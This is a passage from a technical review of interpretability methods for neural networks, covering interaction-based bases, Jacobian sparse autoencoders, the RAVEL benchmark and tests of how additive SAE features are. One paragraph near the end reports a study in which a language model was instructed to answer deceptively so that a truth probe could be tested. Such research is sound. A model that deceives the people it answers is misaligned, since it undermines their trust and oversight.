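The results were clearer for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes. The new basis needed fewer edges than principal components between every pair of layers and for every seed, and 25 edges per pair of layers were enough for nearly full accuracy. In each layer, one axis accounted for almost all of the distinction between animals and vehicles, whereas principal components spread it over several axes. In the final layer, the single axis had an AUROC of 0.932, meaning that it ranks a random vehicle and a random animal in the right order 93.2% of the time, compared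 with 0.946 for the network's own output.

Bushnaq and colleagues also intervened on this direction alone, setting each picture's coordinate to the average for its true group, animal or vehicle. The classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, so later layers do use the coordinate to tell the two groups apart. But the group explained only 54% of the coordinate's variance. The intervention also removed the other 46%, so that part may be noise or may serve a second function that matters less for accuracy.

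The method did not work on GPT-2 Small. Removing 80 to 95% of the interactions raised the loss by 0.1 with both the new basis and principal components, and the new basis had at most a slight advantage. Its first four axes tracked the position of a token in the text, but principal components found such axes too. Most of the other axes were no easier to interpret than principal components. For example, one axis was highest on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H, but neither description fitted the texts on which it was moderately high.

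Normalisation is unlikely to be the main cause, because Bushnaq and colleagues gave the variance used in normalisation its own node in the graph and kept it out of the change of basis. Most edges through the normalisation steps then connected one feature to one feature. More data might have helped a little. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model for which they could use a larger sample, the new basis was consistently sparser across attention and MLP layers. But they judged that a similar gain in GPT-2 Small would still not have made the network understandable.

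The researchers suspect that the method failed because it assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the work, called it mostly a negative result and said sparse dictionaries were a more promising direction. A reader commenting on its summary suggested that the method might miss interactions where a saturated softmax (a step in attention) makes the slopes vanish. The reply was that slopes measured along a whole path from a baseline had given similar results.

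Superposition is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not rule out others. The method could also fail in a layer that has a basis of features, because it requires effects to be perpendicular on average, not disjoint. The linear example with singular axes showed that perpendicular effects can overlap on every readout.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped the assumption that features form a basis. They train two SAEs together, one on the input of an MLP block and one on its output. Their loss is

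(input reconstruction error) + (output reconstruction error) + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

Here Jᵢⱼ is the slope of output feature i with respect to input feature j, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Penalising the absolute values of the slopes drives most of them towards zero, so each output feature should depend on few input features and each input feature should affect few output features. This is a relaxed version of disjoint effects.

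With 32,000 features in each SAE, the Jacobian for one token has about a billion entries. But each SAE keeps only the k strongest features for a token, so with k = 32 at most 1,024 entries can be nonzero. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula for these entries that needs only three matrix multiplications and a few simpler steps, so training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

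In Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the Jacobians had far fewer large entries than those of ordinary SAEs. At λ = 0.5 in the largest model, replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than it did with ordinary SAEs. When λ was above about 1, every measure of reconstruction worsened, almost entirely in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues leave open why the output SAE was affected so much more. The features scored about as well as ordinary ones when a language model had to recognise them from written descriptions.

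As with the Hessian penalty, one has to check that the training did not simply shrink all the slopes. Measures of overall size that weigh all the slopes fell, while measures dominated by the largest slopes stayed roughly the same. Uniform shrinkage would have lowered them all by the same proportion, so most of the change was a real gain in sparsity. The Jacobians were also sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, and the new loss term made a larger difference in the trained ones. This suggests that the method finds structure the models learned.

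Slopes describe only the effects of small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested larger ones. They reduced an input feature's strength by 1 (the median strength was 2.5) and compared the resulting change in each output feature with the slope. The two were close in size for 97.7% of pairs. In most of the exceptions, the output feature's slope was close to zero at the starting point, but the feature switched off when the input fell below some threshold.

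They conclude that the MLP is approximately linear in these features. The check changes only one input feature at a time, so it supports using slopes to predict single-feature effects, but it can't show that the effects of several features add up. For example, the product z₁z₂ passes the check perfectly because it is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, even though the effects of changing z₁ and z₂ don't add up.

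This method also learns its readouts, which risks the same circularity as with linear readouts. Requiring the output features to reconstruct the MLP's output, with only 32 of them active at once, limits this risk. In one pair of input and output features, both were active just before the "'t" in words like "didn't". The published version covers one MLP block at a time and does not handle gated neurons.

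### RAVEL and multi-task distributed alignment search

RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, starts from labelled attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, whereas the methods described so far need no labels. For each of 3,552 cities, it has prompts about the country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

RAVEL scores patches between two entities of the same type. The *Cause* score is the share of patches that change the target attribute to the other entity's value, and the *Iso* score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The *Disentangle* score is their average. Ordinary distributed alignment search trains a subspace only to raise Cause. The multi-task version adds a loss for every other attribute, which penalises changes in the model's answer about that attribute. This directly rewards disjoint effects, as measured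 by the model's answers about the attributes.

The table gives Disentangle scores, in per cent, for Llama2-7B, an open language model.

| what they patched | new entities | new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| selected principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| selected SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| subspace from ordinary alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
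| subspace from multi-task alignment search | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A patch that did nothing would score about 50, the average of a Cause score near 0 and an Iso score near 100, because the benchmark mostly uses questions the model already answers correctly. SAE features and principal components scored below this baseline, and the best method scored 10 to 16 points above it.

Part of this gap reflects how Huang and colleagues selected the features. They chose SAE features with a classifier that reads the activation, but chose neurons by training on the results of patches. *MIB* (2025) later selected SAE features by training on the results of patches too. Supervised alignment search was still best at locating the variables of a causal model, and SAE features were no better than neurons.

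Multi-task training could isolate a city's language from its continent, but not its language from its country or its latitude from its longitude. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, which suggests that the cause lies in the model. Separation improved with depth, and the Iso score for the "country" subspace rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

The method selects a subspace for each labelled attribute, not individual axes. Its best subspaces used about 4% of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 160, which leaves about 13,000 free angles in the choice of axes inside each subspace. The method trains each attribute's subspace separately, so the subspaces for "country" and "continent" can overlap. Because RAVEL patches one attribute at a time, a good score is no evidence that the effects of patching two attributes would add up.

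Later methods raised the scores by making the search more flexible. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network that reads a description such as "the country of a city", chooses which tokens to patch and constructs the subspace. HyperDAS achieved the best results on RAVEL at the time with Llama3-8B, using subspaces of 128 dimensions. Because the second network also reads the model's activations on both prompts, the subspace can differ between pairs of prompts, so there may be no fixed subspace to find axes for. Sun and colleagues also discuss the risk that such a powerful method adds information to the model instead of finding what is already there. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear components substantially improved results in a competition built on *MIB*. If the nonlinear part defines the coordinates, they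 need not correspond to straight axes.

### Labels, step sizes and uniqueness

| method | labels | size of change | test it serves | is the answer unique? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian penalty, frozen network | none | small steps | additive effects | yes, if exact axes exist and their curvatures differ; the search may still miss them |
| orthogonal Jacobian regularisation | none | small steps | perpendicular effects | only without ties |
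| Local Interaction Basis | none | slopes, averaged over data | perpendicular effects on average | yes, if the singular values differ |
| Jacobian SAEs | none | slopes | few effects per feature | no known guarantee |
| multi-task alignment search | attributes | full patches | disjoint effects | no, since axes inside each subspace are free |

Labels fix the readouts before the search begins. This removes much of the circularity but limits the search to attributes that someone thought to label. Without labels, the axes depend on the chosen readouts, which may be pixels, features of the next layer or a second learned dictionary.

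Only multi-task alignment search optimises the same kind of intervention that researchers later use to test a label. The other methods optimise small changes, so how well their axes predict the effects of ablations has to be tested separately. Farnik and colleagues tested this for single features, and the edge ablations in the Local Interaction Basis paper test it indirectly.

A method can determine its axes uniquely without making them useful. The Local Interaction Basis has the most definite solution in the table, but most of its axes in GPT-2 Small were as hard to interpret as principal components. Multi-task alignment search had the clearest success in separating behaviours that people can name, even though its axes are the least definite.

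None of the methods applied to language models optimises for additive effects, but the BigGAN search could do so with few changes. We could fix sixteen axes in a language model, use a set of logit differences as readouts, and replace the step of 0.1 with one as large as an ablation. Each estimate would still take five runs of the frozen network. The variance would be zero for any additive set of axes. The starting points could be activations from real text, although the steps could still lead to activations that no text produces.

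## Sparse autoencoder features tested against rotated axes

Researchers can also measure how additive existing axes are, without searching for better ones. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues compared the features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with random mixtures of those features that span the same subspace. They tested how well the effects of changing one axis at a time predicted the effect of changing several together. The learned features did better in all 18 settings, by a factor of five in some and by almost nothing in one.

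### Keeping and removing sixteen features

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues take the activation at one layer and one token and find the 16 most active features. They keep a random subset of the 16 contributions (strength times direction), giving each an even chance of staying, and subtract the others. Everything else in the activation stays the same. They then run the rest of the model and record one readout. They repeat this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets.

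The main comparison covers three open language models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six behaviours: repeating a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun after a short biography, completing a fact from the CounterFact dataset, finishing the sentence about Mary and John, and answering a greater-than question. The readout is a difference between two logits for every behaviour except fact completion, where it is the logit of the target answer.

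They then fit the readout with a constant plus one number for each feature kept. They estimate these 17 numbers from 256 of the subsets and test the fit on the other 128.

### The SAE Additivity Residual

The *SAE Additivity Residual* is the share of the readout's variance over random subsets that the best sum of single-feature effects does not explain. A residual of 0.05 means this sum explains 95% of the variance.

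To see what the residual consists of, let σᵢ be +1 if feature i stays and −1 if it goes. Any readout of the subset is a unique weighted sum of products of these signs, such as σ₁, σ₁σ₂ and σ₁σ₂σ₃. Different products are uncorrelated when the features stay or go independently with even odds, so the variance is the sum of the squared weights. The best additive fit keeps the constant and the single signs. The weight of any larger product is the interaction of its features, averaged over all states of the other features, divided by 2 for each feature in the product. With V for the variance and Ī(T) for the averaged interaction of the set T,

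residual = (1/V) Σ Ī(T)² / 4^|T|, summed over all sets T of two or more features

A readout that is 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise can be written as ¼ + ¼σ₁ + ¼σ₂ + ¼σ₁σ₂, where each σ is +1 if its feature is present and −1 if it is absent. If the features are independent and each is present half the time, the readout's variance is 3/16. The interaction term contributes 1/16, so the residual is one third of the variance.

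This fit averages each single effect over many backgrounds, whereas an experimenter usually ablates one feature of an intact activation. In the example, ablating either feature alone lowers the readout from 1 to 0. Adding the two effects predicts −1 for ablating both, but the true value is 0. The mean squared error over the four states is 1/4, which is worse than always guessing the average. The residual is therefore a lower limit on the error from adding ordinary ablation effects, and that error can be several times larger.

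### Rotations that keep the sum

Write the 16 contributions side by side as the columns of a matrix D. The alternatives are the columns of DQ, where Q is orthogonal and

Q**1** = **1**

with **1** standing for a list of sixteen ones. This is the condition that keeps the sum of the contributions fixed.

With two features, the only such mixture that changes anything swaps them. With three, one possible mixture replaces each contribution with the result of subtracting it from two thirds of the total. With sixteen, there are 105 free angles, and Ma and colleagues drew eight random mixtures for each prompt.

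The two sets of tested activations resemble each other closely. If s lists a 1 for each contribution kept and a 0 for each one removed, and r is the activation with all 16 removed, then the tested activation is r + DQs. Each entry of s has mean ½ and variance ¼, and the entries are independent. So

mean = r + ½DQ**1** = r + ½D**1**

covariance = ¼DQQᵀDᵀ = ¼DDᵀ

The mean and covariance of the tested activations don't depend on the rotation Q, so a linear readout would have the same mean, the same variance and a residual of zero for either set of axes. The third moments around the mean are also zero for both sets, because exchanging kept and removed contributions reflects the activation through the mean. Any difference in the residual must therefore come from a nonlinear readout together with differences in where the tested activations lie that these moments don't capture.

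Those details can matter a lot. Suppose three contributions of length 1 lie along perpendicular axes, r is zero, and the readout is x₁². With the original contributions, x₁ is 0 or 1 and depends on only one contribution, and the residual is zero. With the two-thirds mixture, x₁ takes the values −1/3, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 4/3. Its mean is still ½ and its variance is still ¼, but the residual of x₁² is 0.23.

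For a quadratic readout with Hessian H, the interaction between contributions dᵢ and dⱼ is dᵢᵀHdⱼ. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the contributions. Rotating the contributions moves squared curvature between the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of DᵀHD without changing the total, as in the search for axes in BigGAN. The experiment measures which set of contributions leaves less squared curvature off the diagonal.

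### Features against random mixtures

The table gives the median residual over 100 prompts, for learned features and then for random mixtures.

| behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeating a name | 0.041, 0.083 | 0.023, 0.058 | 0.059, 0.166 |
| subject-verb agreement | 0.033, 0.076 | 0.022, 0.120 | 0.019, 0.070 |
| pronoun choice | 0.039, 0.081 | 0.024, 0.141 | 0.109, 0.149 |
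| completing a fact | 0.056, 0.094 | 0.055, 0.133 | 0.080, 0.138 |
| Mary and John | 0.021, 0.024 | 0.016, 0.038 | 0.049, 0.079 |
| greater than | 0.022, 0.032 | 0.065, 0.066 | 0.063, 0.178 |

The random mixtures typically have about twice the residual of the features. The gap is smallest for Mistral on greater-than questions, where the unrounded medians are 0.0646 and 0.0656. In that setting, the features have a lower residual than the median of their eight mixtures on 54 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance. They do so on 66 prompts for Gemma on the sentence about Mary and John, and on at least 87 in each of the other sixteen settings.

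A gap as small as Mistral's could easily be noise. When Ma and colleagues drew new subsets for the same prompts, a prompt's estimate typically varied by about 14%. The choice of prompts matters even more, since Mistral's median for the features was 0.042 with 1,000 prompts instead of 100.

Most of the numbers in the table are also small. A sum of single effects explains around 90 to 98% of the variance for the features and at least 82% for the random mixtures. Over these subsets, the models are close to linear whichever axes we use, and using the features removes part of the small amount of interaction.

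### Depth and the size of the change

The residual usually falls towards the end of a network. For name repetition, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 of Mistral to 0.020 at layer 24, and from 0.298 at layer 4 of GPT-2 Small to 0.013 at layer 10. Ma and colleagues followed three behaviours through each of the three main models, and in eight of the nine cases the residual was lower at the last layer they sampled than at the first. The exception was name repetition in Llama, where the residual was 0.200 at layer 8, dropped much lower at layer 21, and rose to 0.256 at layer 27.

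Later activations pass through fewer nonlinear steps before the output, which makes every set of axes more additive. The residuals of the random mixtures also fell at later layers in eight of nine cases, and nothing the SAE learned can have caused that. The fall in the features' residuals is therefore not enough to show that later layers have better features. The features' advantage is the gap between their residuals and those of the random mixtures, and the features had the lower residual in all 33 combinations of model, behaviour and layer.

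Halving each removed contribution lowered the features' residual in eight of nine settings, and the additive fit also ranked subsets more accurately in eight of nine. We would expect this from a smooth readout. Halving all contributions cuts the variance from single effects to about a quarter and the variance from pairwise interactions to about a sixteenth, so a small residual falls to roughly a quarter of its value. The same calculation applies to the random mixtures, so the ratio between the two residuals should stay about the same even as both approach zero. This ratio is better evidence about the axes than a low residual alone, which may only mean that the change was small or the layer late.

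### Pairs of features

Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of features recovered most of the missing variance, often about three quarters of it, though only 28% for Gemma on greater-than questions. Ma and colleagues also checked how well each fit ranked the held-out subsets by their readout. The pair terms raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996, with an increase in all 18 settings. The number of added terms alone does not explain the improvement, because 120 randomly chosen three-way terms did worse than the pairs in every setting.

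Single effects did much worse in an experiment on steering, which adds directions to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions meant to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. They tested 1,024 combinations of these directions on 1,400 questions and measured the share of correct answers.

| fit | residual | rank correlation |
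|---|---|---|
| single effects | 0.642 | 0.587 |
| single effects and pairs | 0.389 | 0.779 |

The sum of single effects does not account for nearly two thirds of the variance here. Other steering directions also combine unpredictably. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 171 pairs of directions for character traits. The two directions reinforced each other in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and they interfered destructively in 40.

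Several things besides the features could account for the jump from a few per cent to 64%. The sixteen directions act at sixteen different layers, so later ones act on activations that earlier ones have already changed. Accuracy can change only when the highest-scoring answer to a question changes, and this kind of threshold creates interactions even if the logits respond additively. Fitting error also contributes. In a separate run with only 384 combinations, the residual for the same number of directions was 0.777.

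Within single subjects, the pairwise terms increased the held-out residual in five of fourteen cases. For law, it rose from 0.769 to 0.928. Each single-subject accuracy comes from only 100 questions. The experiment does not include a comparison with rotated axes, which would be difficult to make because directions at different layers do not lie in one subspace.

### What beating a random mixture shows

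The comparison holds the subspace, the prompt, the readout and the rest of the network fixed, so the difference in residuals comes from the choice of axes. Most evaluations of SAE features cannot establish that much. It is less clear which property of the features causes the difference.

One possible explanation is that some contributions are larger than others. Suppose three contributions of lengths 4, 1 and 1 lie along perpendicular axes, and the readout is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)². This readout treats the three axes alike, so it gives no reason to prefer them to other axes. The residual is still lower for the original contributions, at 0.048, than for the two-thirds mixture, at 0.111, whose effects on the sum inside the brackets are 0, 3 and 3. The median over all sum-preserving mixtures is about 0.08, and none has a lower residual than the original. When one contribution is much larger than the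 rest, most of the curvature involves that contribution alone and counts as a single effect. Mixing evens out the contributions, which turns curvature into interactions between them.

The 16 most active features on a prompt are unlikely to be equally strong, so they would probably have some advantage of this kind even if the later layers responded to their directions no differently than to any others. A stricter control would use only mixtures that also keep the length of each contribution. This adds 15 independent conditions, which should leave about 90 of the 105 angles free, so many mixtures would remain.

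Random mixtures are also a weak baseline. For a quadratic readout whose curvatures along the 16 axes average to zero, a random rotation leaves only about 11% of the squared curvature on the diagonal (ignoring the condition on the sum). The best rotation leaves all of it and the worst leaves none. Random axes are therefore close to the worst available, so the features could easily beat them and still be far from the best.

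Nobody has yet optimised a rotation on this measure and compared it with the features. Such a search would need many prompts and readouts, because some axes nearly always suit any single quadratic readout, which is why one readout was uninformative earlier. But the 16 features change from prompt to prompt, so there is no fixed subspace to optimise over, and a researcher would first have to choose one and collect prompts on which it matters. Jacobian SAEs, whose training does take downstream slopes into account, would be another natural comparison.

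The features' result is more impressive because their directions were fixed in advance for all texts, by training that never used these readouts. But the experiment compares one dictionary with random alternatives, and a different dictionary gives different axes for the same layer. Ma and colleagues examined six SAEs at one layer of Gemma-3 1B and found that reconstruction error barely predicted how often the additive fit got the direction of a change wrong. Choosing the SAE that reconstructs activations best is therefore not a reliable way to find the most additive axes.

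Finally, the experiment gives no evidence about whether the features have disjoint effects. It uses one readout at a time, and all 16 features could push that readout in the same direction with a residual of zero. Comparing the six behaviours would not give that evidence either, because each has its own prompts and selection of features.

### Features whose effects depend on the context

A feature could have a low residual on every prompt and still raise "Rome" on one prompt and lower it on the next. We can label an axis with a behaviour only if its effect is similar across prompts, and Hoang and Chatterjee tested whether it is.

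The researchers studied one layer of Gemma-2-2B with three kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE), each with about 65,000 features. For each feature studied, they collected up to 64 contexts in which it was active, removed it in each, and recorded the changes in the logits of the entire vocabulary as one vector per context. They compared the model's output on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature, so reconstruction error does not count as an effect. They counted a feature as having a single direction only if the average cosine between these vectors was at least 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

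The test started with features that help to change a city's country in the RAVEL benchmark, which might be expected to behave consistently. Across the three SAEs, 10,632 of these features had measurable effects in at least eight contexts. Only 25 of them, about one in 400, had effects in a single direction. Another 14 acted along a single line but in opposite directions in different contexts. Roughly a fifth showed some simpler pattern, usually spread over several directions, and most of the rest fitted no simple description.

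Features involved in working with the prompt itself were even less consistent. Hoang and Chatterjee selected features that were active on at least 90% of examples in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the text or applying an invented rule. Three of the 239 cases had a single direction. In a task where the prompt assigns labels to words, removing nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine comparable features left it at about 94%. But a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different logits each time, so no fixed list of output tokens would describe what it does well, though the label "copying" might.

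The threshold of 0.8 is strict. Suppose a feature always changes the chosen readout by 1, and also has a side effect of size r that points in a new perpendicular direction in each context. The cosine between two of its effects is 1/(1 + r²), which reaches 0.8 only if r is at most ½. So a feature can fail the test even if it changes "Rome minus Paris" by the same amount every time. A uniform shift of all the logits also affects the cosine, though it changes no probabilities. Failing does mean that the feature changes other things besides the chosen readout, and that these other changes vary with the context. If an axis changed only one behaviour, and that behaviour were a fixed combination of logits, all its effects would lie along one line.

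Hoang and Chatterjee did not test rotated axes, so we can't tell from their numbers whether other axes would be more consistent. Perhaps no axes at that layer have fixed effects on the output, because later layers combine them with whatever else the prompt contains.

Effects can be unstable even on a single readout. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) changed one SAE feature at a time while Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions. Their readout was the logit of the correct letter minus that of the strongest wrong letter. When they intervened on the text of the question or the options, the features they selected moved this readout by an average of 0.187 in either direction, compared with 0.146 for random active features. But the increases and decreases nearly cancelled, averaging +0.002 for the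 question and −0.005 for the options. When they reordered the answers or reworded the prompt, the selected features were not detectably more consistent in direction than random ones.

Part of this may be due to the readout. A feature that always favours the letter A helps when A is correct and hurts when it isn't. Nourbakhsh and colleagues removed the features most closely tied to letters and formats beforehand, which should reduce the problem but may not eliminate it.

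They also varied the size of the change. Adding four standard deviations of a feature's strength instead of one raised the average effect only from 0.164 to 0.268, whereas the effect on a linear readout would have quadrupled. The effect increased with each step up in strength, over the three strengths they tried, for 51.8% of the combinations of feature and prompt. If the three effects were in random order, this would happen for about 17%. So strength matters, but for nearly half the combinations, a larger change at some point had a smaller effect.

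### What activations reveal about interventions

Researchers usually choose which features to study by how their activity relates to a behaviour. For example, they might pick the features that are most active when the model answers "Rome". Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such data do not in general determine the effect of changing a feature, or even whether the effect is positive or negative.

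Suppose all the activations that a set of prompts produces lie in a plane. We can change the function that the later layers compute by adding a term that is zero everywhere in the plane and rises as steeply as we like in a perpendicular direction. The outputs on all the prompts stay the same, and so does any score computed from activations and outputs, but moving an activation out of the plane now has a different effect. In the small network that illustrated the patching illusion, for example, h₁ equals the output on every input, but changing h₁ doesn't change the output.

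Guo and colleagues used evaluation groups of at most eleven prompts each, so the activations in each group varied in at most ten dimensions out of thousands. Nearly all of a typical feature's direction lay outside those dimensions.

Across four combinations of model and SAE, a linear probe fitted to activations and outputs correctly predicted the sign of the effect of removing a feature in 17 to 35% of cases. The gradient, which measures the slope of the actual network, was correct in 91 to 97%. The probes scored worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong, and they often predicted about zero for features that were active only at tokens that were not part of the probes' input. When the probes did predict an effect, they greatly overstated it. The network's typical slope was only 3 to 5% of the probe's coefficient.

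Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap with a probe for truth. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked SAE features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how steeply the model's answer changed with each feature. Only about 12% of the top features in one ranking were also near the top of the other. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The share of flipped answers peaked when about 96 features were removed and then fell, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

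An SAE also learns only from activations, so its training doesn't guarantee that its features interact less than other axes. They did interact less in Ma and colleagues' experiment, but this is an empirical finding and might not hold for another model or dictionary.

Gradients are a quick way to screen features, since a single backward pass gives the slope for all of them. Guo and colleagues found that the slope still predicted the sign of the effect correctly for nearly all features when they changed each feature by as much as its highest observed strength. At five times that size, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. But gradients cannot replace experiments on subsets of features, because in a linear prediction the effects of separate changes add up for any set of axes.
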